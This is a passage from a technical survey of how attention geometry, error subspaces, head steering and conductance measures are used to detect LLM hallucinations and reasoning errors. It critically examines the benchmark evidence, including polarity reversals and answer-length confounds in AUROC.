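The researchers took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. For pairs of versions of the same message, they compared several distances with the actual difference between the model's next-token distributions. The table gives average rank correlations:

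| How the distance is computed | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between the prompts' vectors | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pullback metric at one of the two prompts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Six points on the line between the prompts | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The last method is accurate but has little practical use as a predictor, because it takes six passes through the model for each pair, while one ordinary pass per prompt gives the exact difference. A useful shortcut would predict which edits matter from the original message alone. This approach worked better than straight-line distance on GPT-2 (0.35 against 0.06) but no better on Qwen3 (0.22 against 0.21).

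The study measures how sensitive the first token of the reply is to wording. It doesn't test whether the metric predicts errors, since nobody labelled the replies as right or wrong. In one message, replacing "you" with "Vous" caused the largest change of all 50 edits because the model switched to French. The system prompt required answers in the customer's language, so the switch was arguably correct. A model that repeats the same false answer however the question is worded would show very small distances.

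The metric also covers the whole model, including the feed-forward networks. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied it to vectors at intermediate layers, and the same approach could be used for the output of a single head. They used it to change a predicted verb form, such as "run" to "runs", while affecting other predictions as little as possible. They didn't study errors either.

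### When the outputs of attention are flat

*Gating Enables Curvature* studies the shapes that the outputs of an attention head can form. With three tokens and fixed value vectors, every output is a weighted average of those vectors, so it lies in the triangle with the vectors as corners. More tokens give a higher-dimensional version of the same shape. The paper proves that the set of possible outputs is intrinsically flat, meaning it has the geometry of ordinary Euclidean space.

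Under the Fisher–Rao distance, the attention rows lie on a sphere, but the outputs lie in a flat space. This is because the paper treats each output vector as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, which makes the Fisher–Rao distance between outputs equal to straight-line distance. Any curvature must then come from the shape of the set of outputs.

Some recent models add a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The gate can bend a flat set of outputs into a curved one. In the paper's example, the ungated outputs lie on a plane of points (2 + *a*, 2 + *b*, 2), and the gate divides each point by its distance from the origin. The point (2, 2, 2) moves to about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and (3, 2, 2) to about (0.73, 0.49, 0.49). Both lie on a sphere of radius 1, which has a curvature of 1.

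The flatness result depends on fixed value vectors, but in a working transformer they change with the text, so the triangle moves. The paper's proof for a full attention block gives every token equal weight and chooses inputs that produce the required value vectors. If we instead choose inputs whose value vectors trace a sphere, the same block produces a sphere without a gate. Even with fixed value vectors, the outputs for a particular collection of texts can form a curved surface inside the flat set.

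The theorem describes what an architecture can express and doesn't provide a detector, because the set of possible outputs has the same geometry whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The experiments used small models that classified points on a plane, with no language or hallucinations. When the boundary between the classes was curved, models with stronger gates had higher estimated curvature and higher accuracy, and the correlation between curvature and accuracy was 0.79. Stronger gates gave no consistent advantage when the boundary was straight. These results compare whole models, so they don't show that a particular answer with high curvature is more likely to be correct.

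### An error subspace for each head

In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) use head outputs to detect and correct reasoning errors. They have a model attempt each training problem up to eight times and keep the problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem and head, they average the output vectors over all tokens of the correct solutions, do the same for the incorrect ones, and take the difference between the two averages. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes much of the effect of its topic and difficulty.

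They then find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems, using singular value decomposition. These directions span the head's error subspace. If the rows of *B* are the directions, *a* is the head's current output and *μ* is its average output in correct solutions, the proximity score is

$$d = \lVert B(a-\mu)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a head has three-dimensional outputs and the error subspace is the first axis. If *μ* is (1, 0, 2) and the current output is (4, 1, 2), the deviation is (3, 1, 0). Only the 3 lies in the error subspace, so the score is 9.

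The subspace is flat and the distance is ordinary squared distance, although the paper calls this construction a manifold. Squaring discards the sign, so an output of (−2, 1, 2) would also score 9, even if errors usually move this head in the positive direction. Because the average for correct solutions to a new problem is unknown, *μ* is an average over all the training problems. Differences between problems, which the construction of the subspace removed, can therefore affect the score again.

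Li and colleagues tested detection on mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, with different problems for training and testing. They took the highest score in each solution and computed AUROC for each head in four layers. Only some heads exceeded 0.65, the level the paper uses to mark a useful signal. This supports a modest, localised signal, but not the paper's description of the two groups as "highly separable". Longer solutions will also tend to score higher, because a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. The labels apply to whole solutions, so the test doesn't show that the score rises at the step where the error occurs.

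### Steering a head back

During generation, the method monitors the one or three heads that detect errors best. When a head's score exceeds a threshold, the method removes some or all of the deviation inside the error subspace:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \alpha\,B^{\top}B\,(a-\mu).$$

In the example, *α* = 1 changes (4, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2), and *α* = 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 1, 2).

The threshold is a percentile of the scores in correct solutions, so the method will sometimes alter correct reasoning. At the 95th percentile, it would intervene at about 5% of the tokens in those solutions, or about 20 tokens in a 400-token solution.

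The percentages of problems solved, for two models on two mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks, are:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | With steering | Gemma-4-E4b | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| MBPP | 56.2 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Accuracy rose with steering in all eight comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without it overlap every time. On HumanEval, each model solved seven more of the 164 problems with steering. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real effect, especially since both versions answered the same questions. A better test would compare how many answers steering corrected with how many it spoiled, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

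The largest gain is probably an overestimate, because the 53.0% on MATH-500 is the best result from six settings that Li and colleagues tried on that same benchmark. The six averaged 50.7%, still above the 47.8% without steering. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the strength of the correction. With three heads, it was 50.2% at *α* = 0.3, 49.8% at 0.5, 49.2% at 0.7 and 53.0% at 1.0. With 500 problems, differences of this size could easily be noise.

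An earlier method that adds a fixed vector to head outputs did about as well for Gemma on mathematics, with 64.6% on MATH-500 and 91.3% on GSM8K. But it lowered Gemma's HumanEval result to 46.3%. Intervening only when the score is high may help avoid such drops.

### What a successful intervention shows about cause

A detector can work even if the signal it uses plays no part in producing errors. Intervention can provide stronger evidence that a signal contributes to errors, because it can show that changing a head's output changes the answer. But a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the error subspace contains the cause of the errors, since moving a head's output towards its average might steady the model whichever directions the method used.

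Li and colleagues don't report repeating the procedure with a random subspace of the same size, which is the obvious control. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows why this control matters for methods that adapt to the text. It trains a rule that sets how strongly to push the model's vectors at each token. With this rule, random directions averaged 63.1 across 11 tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 24.7 at a fixed strength. Learned directions averaged 83.6 with the rule, but random directions were competitive with them on six tasks, including GSM8K. Much of the benefit can therefore come from the rule for when and how much to intervene.

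A random subspace may still be too easy a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a random subspace usually contains only a small share of the signal. Four random directions in a head with 128 dimensions would contain about 3% of it on average. A learned subspace can contain much more, so removing it will have a larger effect even if it is unrelated to errors. A fairer control would remove other directions that the head uses as heavily as the learned ones.

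The choice of heads needs a control too. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, compares its selected heads with 20 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. It also draws 20 sets that match the selected heads in their amount of attention to the image.

The intervention must also reach the intended head. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a common mistake is to edit a slice of the attention output after the layer has mixed its heads, which changes contributions from all of them. Li and colleagues avoid this by editing each head before mixing.

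*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) restores a model's original answer after a persuasive prompt has changed it, by replacing part of the output of a few heads. Replacing only a small subspace of that output worked about as well as replacing all of it, and replacing everything outside the subspace changed the answer's probability by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is much better evidence that the subspace matters than a gain in accuracy alone.

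A signal that detects hallucination may not help prevent it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The output of a single head separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds also separated them perfectly, but adding this difference during generation made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. *COMPASS* (2026) similarly reports that many heads contain information about correctness, but only a few change the answer when altered.

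The role of attention heads also depends on the type of error. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found that switching off single heads could repair wrong predictions in multi-step reasoning while preserving correct ones. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studied answers with the wrong plus or minus sign, switching off either a leading head or all the attention in its layer corrected none of 147 errors.

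A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct hallucinations in seven models by adding a probe's direction to the hidden state, but corrected none. They note that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that changing one layer at one position may be too weak.

Even if steering corrects errors, that would reveal little about the geometry of attention weights, because the method changes a head's output without changing that head's attention weights. Later layers may then attend differently. Li and colleagues show two problems in which later tokens attended more to certain earlier ones after a correction, but two examples can't establish that this change in attention is why the answers improve.

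### A curve fitted to correct answers

*Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (Shamsi, 2026) models correct answers instead of errors. As the model generates text, its final-layer hidden state traces a path with one point per token. The detector summarises this path with six numbers: its average and maximum curvature, its straightness, its average and largest step, and where it curves most. This curvature is unrelated to the Ricci curvature of an attention graph.

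Each answer becomes a point in six dimensions. The method estimates how densely the correct answers fill this space and finds the density ridge, a curve that follows the crest of the densest region. The model answers a new question five times, and a large average distance between these answers and the ridge signals hallucination.

Shamsi designed the method for cases where labels are scarce, but used 200 questions with five answers each, or up to 1,000 labelled answers. The ridge uses only the correct answers, but an earlier step needs both correct and incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.971 for Mistral-7B on HaluEval, against 0.913 for the model's own log-probability, and 0.994 for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K.

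These scores are far above those of the individual heads in Li and colleagues' study, but the tests aren't comparable. Shamsi's test sets had only 60 questions. The results also come from different versions of the method for different models and datasets, which inflates the scores if Shamsi chose each version by its test results. Shamsi kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least three to six times, which excludes those it almost always gets wrong. All the ridge versions ranked above three simpler distance measures, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same six numbers, so it is unclear how much the ridge contributes.

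## Direction of flow and what symmetric measures miss

Attention has a direction. In the three-token example, token 3 draws on token 1, but token 1 can't draw on token 3. Several of the measures described so far ignore direction and treat an attention weight as a symmetric connection between two tokens. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that a large class of measures can't recover the direction. It also reports that one connectivity measure tends to be low for hallucinated answers on one benchmark and high for them on another.

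### Conductance and the second singular value

Dahlem and colleagues first rescale the attention matrix, dividing each weight by the square roots of its row total and its column total. The row totals are 1, so only the column total *c_j* matters:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_j}}.$$

They call *M* the degree-normalized attention operator. Its largest singular value is always 1. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of Viganò and colleagues' token difference operator. For the three-token example, those eigenvalues were 1, 0.17 and 0.07, so the singular values are 1, 0.41 and 0.26.

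The second singular value, *σ*₂, is close to 1 when two groups of tokens exchange almost no attention. It is 0.99 for the four-token head X, which has a bottleneck, and 0.82 for head Y, which has none.

Conductance measures a bottleneck more directly. List every token twice, once as a reader and once as a source, and connect each reader to its sources with the attention weights. Then split this graph into two groups, *S* and the rest. The conductance of the split is

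$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{weight that crosses the split}}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S),\ \mathrm{vol}(\text{rest}))},$$

where the volume of a group is the sum of its nodes' edge weights. The conductance *φ* of the whole graph is the lowest value that any split gives. In the three-token example, the best split separates both copies of token 1 from the other tokens. The weights 0.6 and 0.7 cross it, and the smaller group has a volume of 2.7 (1 for each of two readers, plus 0.6 and 0.1 for the two sources). The conductance is 1.3/2.7, or about 0.48.

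The Cheeger inequality ties the two quantities together:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1-\sigma_2 \le 2\phi.$$

For the example, the inequality is 0.12 ≤ 0.59 ≤ 0.96. If *σ*₂ is close to 1, the left side forces *φ* to be small, so the graph must have a bottleneck. The inequality is useful because finding the exact conductance of a large graph is computationally intractable, while *σ*₂ is easy to compute. To estimate conductance itself, Dahlem and colleagues rank the nodes by the second singular vector and try only the splits that follow this ranking.

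The inequality holds for the graph with the original attention weights. Dahlem and colleagues define conductance on the rescaled weights of *M*, where it can fail. For example, suppose each of 100 later tokens gives half of its attention to the first token and half to itself. Then 1 − *σ*₂ is 0.29, but twice the conductance of the rescaled graph is at most 0.09. In GPT-2, 18% to 19% of heads had a split between earlier and later text with a conductance below 0.2 on the original weights, compared with 36% to 42% on the rescaled weights.

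### Too little mixing and too much

Dahlem and colleagues describe two opposite ways for attention to fail. It can concentrate on too few tokens and miss relevant context, or it can spread so thinly that the relevant tokens hardly count. They associate the first failure with low conductance and the second with high conductance. The table shows what happens when we split a text of 100 tokens in the middle:

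| How each token attends | Weight that crosses the middle | Conductance of this split |
|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly to itself and the nine tokens before it | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Evenly to itself and all earlier tokens | 34.4 | 0.52 |
| Only to the first token | 50 | 1 |

The second and third rows are the paper's two model cases. If attention reaches back only *w* tokens, the conductance of a split after token *t* is at most *w* divided by the length of the shorter part. The conductance of a middle split therefore shrinks towards 0 as the text grows. Dahlem and colleagues prove that if attention is uniform, every split between earlier and later text has a conductance of at least 0.2, however long the text is.

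In the last row, all attention goes to one token. This is as concentrated as attention can be, yet it gives the highest conductance because every token shares the same source. Low conductance therefore means that parts of the text are isolated from each other, not that attention is concentrated. Consistent with this, average attention entropy and conductance were almost uncorrelated.

High conductance isn't an error in itself either. Dahlem and colleagues say that whether diffuse attention leads to wrong answers depends on the task and has to be tested.

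### Why singular values can't show direction

The paper's example has two tokens. In the first matrix, token 2 reads from token 1. In the second, its transpose, token 1 reads from token 2:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared singular values of *M* are the eigenvalues of *M*ᵀ*M*, which is diagonal with entries 1 and 0. Those of *M*ᵀ are the eigenvalues of *MM*ᵀ, which is diagonal with entries 0 and 1. *M* and *M*ᵀ therefore have the same singular values, 1 and 0, although information flows in opposite directions.

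Any square matrix *M* has the same singular values as its transpose. *M* can be decomposed as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections. Its transpose is *V*Σ*U*ᵀ, with the same Σ. A measure that depends only on singular values therefore gives *M* and *M*ᵀ the same score. So does a measure of the average of *M* and *M*ᵀ, because transposing *M* doesn't change that average. Conductance also gives both the same score, because reversing the direction swaps readers and sources but doesn't change any edge weight.

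Dahlem and colleagues call this orientation blindness. These measures can still reflect how lopsided a matrix is, but not which of the two directions it has.

### Which detectors the theorem covers

The attention score from *LLM-Check* misses the direction of flow because it depends only on each attention matrix's diagonal, which stays the same when the matrix is transposed. The Fiedler value that Noël uses also misses direction, because the method averages each matrix with its transpose. Noël cites a version of the Cheeger inequality to interpret a low Fiedler value as a bottleneck.

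Dahlem and colleagues also include LapEigvals because, they say, its features come from symmetrized matrices. But the method Binkowski and colleagues published doesn't symmetrize anything. Its eigenvalues depend on the attention each token receives, and reversing the direction turns attention received into attention given. If we transpose the three-token matrix and apply the same formula, the eigenvalues change from −0.23, −0.10 and 0 to 0, 0.10 and 0.23. So LapEigvals can distinguish the two directions, as can SinkProbe.

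The theorem does apply to some adaptations of LapEigvals. *CHORD* (2026), which tests whether detectors trained on one model work on another, symmetrizes each head's matrix before computing the Laplacian. Symmetrizing makes the features easier to compare across models but removes the information about direction that the original method kept.

Topological divergence, the measure that Bazarova and colleagues use in TOHA, falls outside the theorem's main result because it isn't computed from singular values or eigenvalues. However, TOHA also ignores direction. Its graph is undirected, so transposing the matrix wouldn't change the score as long as the same tokens count as prompt and answer. This loses little because the tokens are already labeled as prompt or answer, and the answer always comes after the prompt, so any attention between them must run from answer to prompt. The directed form of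 Forman curvature does depend on direction, because its formula treats incoming and outgoing edges differently.

### What the causal mask already settles

A broader reply to the theorem is that a causal model can never produce both an attention matrix and its transpose, unless every token attends only to itself. The causal mask fixes the direction of each edge in advance, and transposing the matrix moves the weights below the diagonal to above it, where the mask forbids them.

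Symmetrizing a causal matrix doesn't lose information. The edge of 0.35 between tokens 1 and 3 can only have come from a weight of 0.7 from token 3 to token 1, so anyone who knows the mask can rebuild the original matrix. Dahlem and colleagues prove a closely related result, that a matrix and its transpose are the only pair that the full set of direction-blind measures can't tell apart.

A single measure can still miss a difference in flow. Suppose that in one head, tokens 2 and 3 each give 0.4 of their attention to token 1 and the rest to themselves. In another head, token 3 gives 0.4 to each of tokens 1 and 2 and keeps 0.2, while token 2 attends only to itself. Information flows from one token to two others in the first head, and from two tokens to one in the second. Both matrices are causal, but their symmetrized graphs have the same shape, with two edges of 0.2 that meet at one token.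 The Fiedler value is therefore 0.2 for both heads. The second singular value differs (0.77 against 0.85) because its graph keeps readers and sources separate.

For ordinary language models, then, the theorem matters little. In practice, information is lost because the measures reduce a graph to one or two numbers, and what is lost depends on the measure. The theorem matters more for models without a causal mask, such as BERT, in which a token can attend to both earlier and later ones. But these models may also have less directional information to lose. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to predict the next token makes its learned attention parameters directional, while training it on context from both sides makes them more symmetric.

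### The asymmetry coefficient

To complement conductance, Dahlem and colleagues propose a coefficient that measures how far a matrix is from being symmetric:

$$G = \frac{\lVert M - M^{\top} \rVert}{2\,\lVert M \rVert},$$

where ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) *G* is 0 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.42 for the three-token example. It has the same value for a matrix and its transpose, so it shows how much asymmetry there is but not which way it points. Dahlem and colleagues say this explicitly and suggest a signed measure as future work.

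In a causal model, *G* has a simpler meaning. Every weight below the diagonal faces a zero above it, which gives

$$G^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i M_{ii}^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}\right).$$

*G* therefore depends only on the share of the squared weights that lies on the diagonal. It is 0 when every token attends only to itself and reaches its maximum of about 0.71 when no token attends to itself. Like the *LLM-Check* score, it measures self-attention, but with a different formula and rescaling. We don't need *G* to find a head in which tokens attend only to themselves, because such a head also has a conductance of 0 and a *σ*₂ of 1.

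### Opposite polarity on two benchmarks

Dahlem and colleagues tested the measures on HaluEval and MedHallu, a benchmark of medical questions. They used forced scoring on the answers the benchmarks supply.

On HaluEval, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance. On average, 47.5% of them fell into the lowest third of all answers, compared with 33% expected by chance. On MedHallu they tended to have high conductance, with 45.1% in the highest third. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the effect was larger on HaluEval (Cohen's *d* = −2.6, not adjusted for answer length) than on MedHallu (*d* = +0.3). Conductance was lower for HaluEval's hallucinated answers in all 12 layers, while on MedHallu it was higher mainly in the middle layers.

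The paper presents this reversal as a prediction of its theory, under which benchmarks dominated by bottlenecks should have the opposite polarity to those dominated by diffuse attention. But the evidence that HaluEval is a bottleneck benchmark and MedHallu a diffuse one is the conductance of their hallucinated answers. The theory allows either polarity on any benchmark, so it would also have been consistent with the opposite result or with no reversal. Testing the prediction would require an independent way to determine which kind of failure a benchmark contains before measuring conductance.

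The next table gives length-controlled AUROC, which compares answers of similar length. The feature for conductance is the average of the highest quarter of values. The feature for *σ*₂ and *G* is how much the value varies across heads and layers.

| Model | HaluEval: conductance | *σ*₂ | *G* | MedHallu: conductance | *σ*₂ | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
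| Pythia-160M | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5, decoder | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

On HaluEval, conductance and *σ*₂ scored between 0.66 and 0.79 across LLaMA-3.1-8B, SmolLM2-1.7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the signal isn't limited to the small, older models on which Dahlem and colleagues did most of their analysis. It is much weaker on MedHallu and, in most models, on TruthfulQA.

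These scores are slightly inflated because Dahlem and colleagues report the higher of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC. This uses the labels to decide whether high or low values indicate hallucination, and it means no score can fall below 0.5. A score of 0.55 on MedHallu's 618 test answers is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The features that work best fit the bottleneck explanation poorly. In Pythia-160M on HaluEval, the highest quarter of conductance values gave an AUROC of 0.82 and the lowest quarter gave 0.62, although bottlenecks should appear in the lowest quarter. Dahlem and colleagues argue that the most informative part of the distribution need not be the part where the failure occurs. That is possible, but the bottleneck explanation then has less support than the AUROC suggests.

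*G* detected hallucinations at close to chance in most models. The two exceptions were Pythia-160M, where correct answers had a higher *G* than hallucinated ones, and the decoder of Flan-T5, where they had a lower *G*. Since both use a causal mask, correct answers had relatively less self-attention in Pythia-160M and more in Flan-T5. Dahlem and colleagues suggest a separate explanation for each, based on position encoding for Pythia-160M and on access to the input text for Flan-T5, and call both unconfirmed. *G* did not perform as well in other sizes of Pythia or in the newer models, so the Pythia-160M result may be peculiar to that one trained model.

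Adding *G* to a probe on conductance and *σ*₂ raised AUROC by an average of 0.012 over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was statistically significant in five of them. In a separate test of LLaMA-3.1-8B on HaluEval, AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.745. The paper attributes such gains to information about direction that the other measures lack. In causal models, they more likely come from information about self-attention.

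### Polarity in other studies

Attention to images shows a similar reversal. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, tested whether individual heads attend more or less to the image when a model hallucinates. The direction of the change flipped between two benchmarks, POPE-9000 and COCO-500, and the layers with the strongest signal differed from model to model. None of the six attention features tested had a stable direction across heads, models and tasks. The study concludes that the information lies in the pattern across heads, which averaging over a layer can cancel out.

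Detectors that don't use attention can have the same problem. In *HalluScan* (2026), which tested models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of six such detectors gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. One of the three assumes that a model's sampled answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong, but these small models tended to repeat the same common misconception when wrong and to phrase correct answers in varied ways. *HalluScan* reversed the three detectors' scores before comparing the methods. The reversal mattered less for the other two of these detectors, because their scores were nearly the same for every answer.

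### What survives when each token's total is fixed

Conductance could differ between right and wrong answers for two reasons. Some tokens may receive more attention in total, or the same totals may come from different tokens. Dahlem and colleagues separate these possibilities with a degree-preserving null. For each attention matrix, they generate random matrices in which every token gives and receives the same total attention as in the original. They measure how many standard deviations the real matrix's conductance lies from that of the random ones. If this adjusted score no longer separates right from wrong answers, the original signal came from the totals.

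The test can detect differences like the one between the four-token heads X and Y. They have the same row and column totals, so each could serve as a random version of the other, but their weights connect different tokens. This gives X a conductance of 0.005 and Y a conductance of 0.125, so conductance can contain information beyond the totals.

In the real data, the adjustment reduced the AUROC of conductance to between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing, while *σ*₂ kept 0.72 to 0.80. Conductance thus seems to detect hallucinations mainly through which tokens receive attention. SinkProbe uses the same information, which takes only a column sum to compute. Dahlem and colleagues reply that this doesn't make conductance redundant, because attention concentrated on a few tokens creates the bottlenecks. That may be how the signal arises, but a detector could still get it directly from the column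 sums.

The result for *σ*₂ suggests that it matters which tokens attend to which, as well as how much attention each token receives. LapEigvals, SinkProbe and the *LLM-Check* score can't measure this because they use only column totals, the diagonal or both.

Two other results in the paper make this division less certain. In Pythia-160M, conductance and *σ*₂, averaged over all heads and layers, had a correlation of −0.99 across answers. They are nearly interchangeable before the adjustment, so any difference after it must come from the small part they don't share or from how the test combines the heads. The paper also reports that adjusting scores with random matrices, including degree-preserving ones, raised AUROC by 6 to 8 points, but it doesn't explain how this fits with conductance's drop to near chance.

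### Labelled examples and the sign of the score

Dahlem and colleagues call their measures "zero-shot" because computing them requires no labels, but they estimate that setting the polarity and threshold requires 50 to 100 labelled examples.

That is enough when the signal is strong, but a weak measure can appear to point the wrong way by chance. With 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers, this would happen about 4% of the time for a true AUROC of 0.60 and about 19% of the time for 0.55, which is typical of the weaker results on MedHallu. With 25 answers of each kind, the figures are about 11% and 27%. Choosing the wrong direction is worse than having no detector, because it turns an AUROC of 0.60 into 0.40.

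The labelled examples also need to resemble the answers the detector will check. A polarity chosen on HaluEval would be wrong on MedHallu, and more examples from HaluEval wouldn't help. Even within one benchmark, the polarity of conductance was the same for shorter and longer answers in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Dahlem and colleagues attribute this to errors in the conductance estimate, which vary with length.

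A measure that recovered direction would have the same problem. Dahlem and colleagues tried a signed score that compares *M* − *M*ᵀ with a fixed template. It added some information where attention was strongly directional, but it wasn't a reliable detector across models. We can't tell from the direction of information flow whether it leads to right or wrong answers. A trained probe learns a separate sign for each feature, but even those signs can be wrong for a new kind of question.

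## Length, subject matter and labels as rival explanations

A detector can separate right answers from wrong ones without responding to the error. If wrong answers tend to be longer, any statistic that changes with length will seem to detect them. The subject of a question and the labelling method can mislead in the same way. Length is the most serious problem for attention, because almost every statistic described so far depends on the number of tokens.

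### Why attention statistics change with length

Every row sums to 1, so a longer text leaves less attention for each token. In a head that always divides its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the attention score therefore falls with length. Other statistics change too, although the head follows the same rule in every text:

| Statistic | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of a row | 1.5 | 3.6 |
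| Average attention the first token receives | 0.29 | 0.05 |

No single correction for length works for every head. If a head attends evenly to only the last ten tokens, its entropy levels off at 2.3, so a correction designed for the first head would be wrong for it. Dahlem and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2, where an eigenvalue of the attention graph had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing the eigenvalue by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

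### Answer length as a detector

Dahlem and colleagues also tested length on its own. They took 300 examples from each of three benchmarks and used the length of the answer as the only feature:

| Benchmark | Median answer length | Correlation between length and hallucination | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 7 tokens | +0.70 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 31 tokens | −0.21 | 0.74 |
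| TruthfulQA | 10 tokens | −0.13 | 0.56 |

On HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. On the other two benchmarks the hallucinated answers tend to be slightly shorter. (An AUROC of 0.74 is higher than a correlation of −0.21 would suggest, perhaps because the two figures come from different samples.)

A high score on HaluEval's supplied answers means little without a check for length. Khazem's thermodynamic probe did best on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.860, but if Khazem used the same supplied answers, counting tokens would have scored higher. Length seems to matter less when models write their own answers. Van Dijk found that length gave an AUROC of 0.64 on TriviaQA, and Voronkova and colleagues found that it gave less than 0.59 for computer programs.

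Length can also affect the labels. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". A common automatic score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that match the reference (here 1/6) and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (here 1). The longer answer scores 0.29, while "Paris" alone scores 1. With a cut-off of 0.3, the longer answer is labelled a hallucination although it is correct, and a detector whose score rises with length would be counted as right for flagging it.

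Dahlem and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) proved that a length bias shared by the detector's scores and the labels distorts AUROC rankings. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple rules based on answer length can match complex detectors under standard automatic evaluation. All five developers of LapEigvals worked on the second study.

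### Length-controlled AUROC

To control for length, Dahlem and colleagues compare answers of similar length. They sort the answers by length into bins of equal size. Each bin must contain at least 25 pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct answer, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin must be below 0.10. They use the fewest bins that meet these conditions.

Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and they keep only the part of the score that the line doesn't explain. They then compute an AUROC for each bin and average the results:

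$$\text{AUROC}_{LC} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_{+,b}\,n_{-,b}}{\sum_{b'} n_{+,b'}\,n_{-,b'}},$$

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in a bin. The weight of a bin is its share of all the pairs.

For example, suppose a score only measures length. Four short answers all score 0.2, and one of them is hallucinated. Four long answers all score 0.8, and three of them are hallucinated. The ordinary AUROC is 0.75, with ties counted as half. Within each length bin the scores are identical, so each bin's AUROC is 0.5, and so is the length-controlled AUROC.

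The method works poorly where length almost determines the label. A bin in which 99% of the answers are hallucinated has only a twenty-fifth as many pairs as a balanced bin of the same size. The HaluEval result therefore comes mostly from answers of medium length, and Dahlem and colleagues warn that this result is still the most confounded of the three.

Controlling for length can also discard a real sign of error if a model writes more when it doesn't know the answer. This isn't a concern for answers supplied by a benchmark, because their length reflects how someone built the benchmark.

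### What remains after length control

Controlling for length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28, though Dahlem and colleagues don't say for which measure and model. On HaluEval, conductance and the second singular value *σ*₂ scored 0.95 to 0.98 in Pythia-160M and Flan-T5 before the control, about the same as length alone. Afterwards they scored 0.62 to 0.84, depending on how these measures were summarised over heads. In GPT-2, they scored only 0.70 to 0.73 before the control, and the scores for the best summaries barely changed.

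The length control affected other signals less. It reduced detection performance by 0.13 for conductance in Pythia-160M and by about 0.09 for scores based on hidden states. Performance was almost unchanged for the entropy of the output probabilities, because that score is an average over tokens and doesn't shift systematically with length.

Length could also be a simple explanation for the polarity reversal between HaluEval and MedHallu. Hallucinated answers are longer on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu. A measure that falls as a text grows, as conductance does in heads that attend only to recent tokens, would be low for hallucinations on HaluEval and high for those on MedHallu, which is the pattern conductance shows. The length-controlled scores don't show the polarity, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

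### Which properties of an answer the statistics follow

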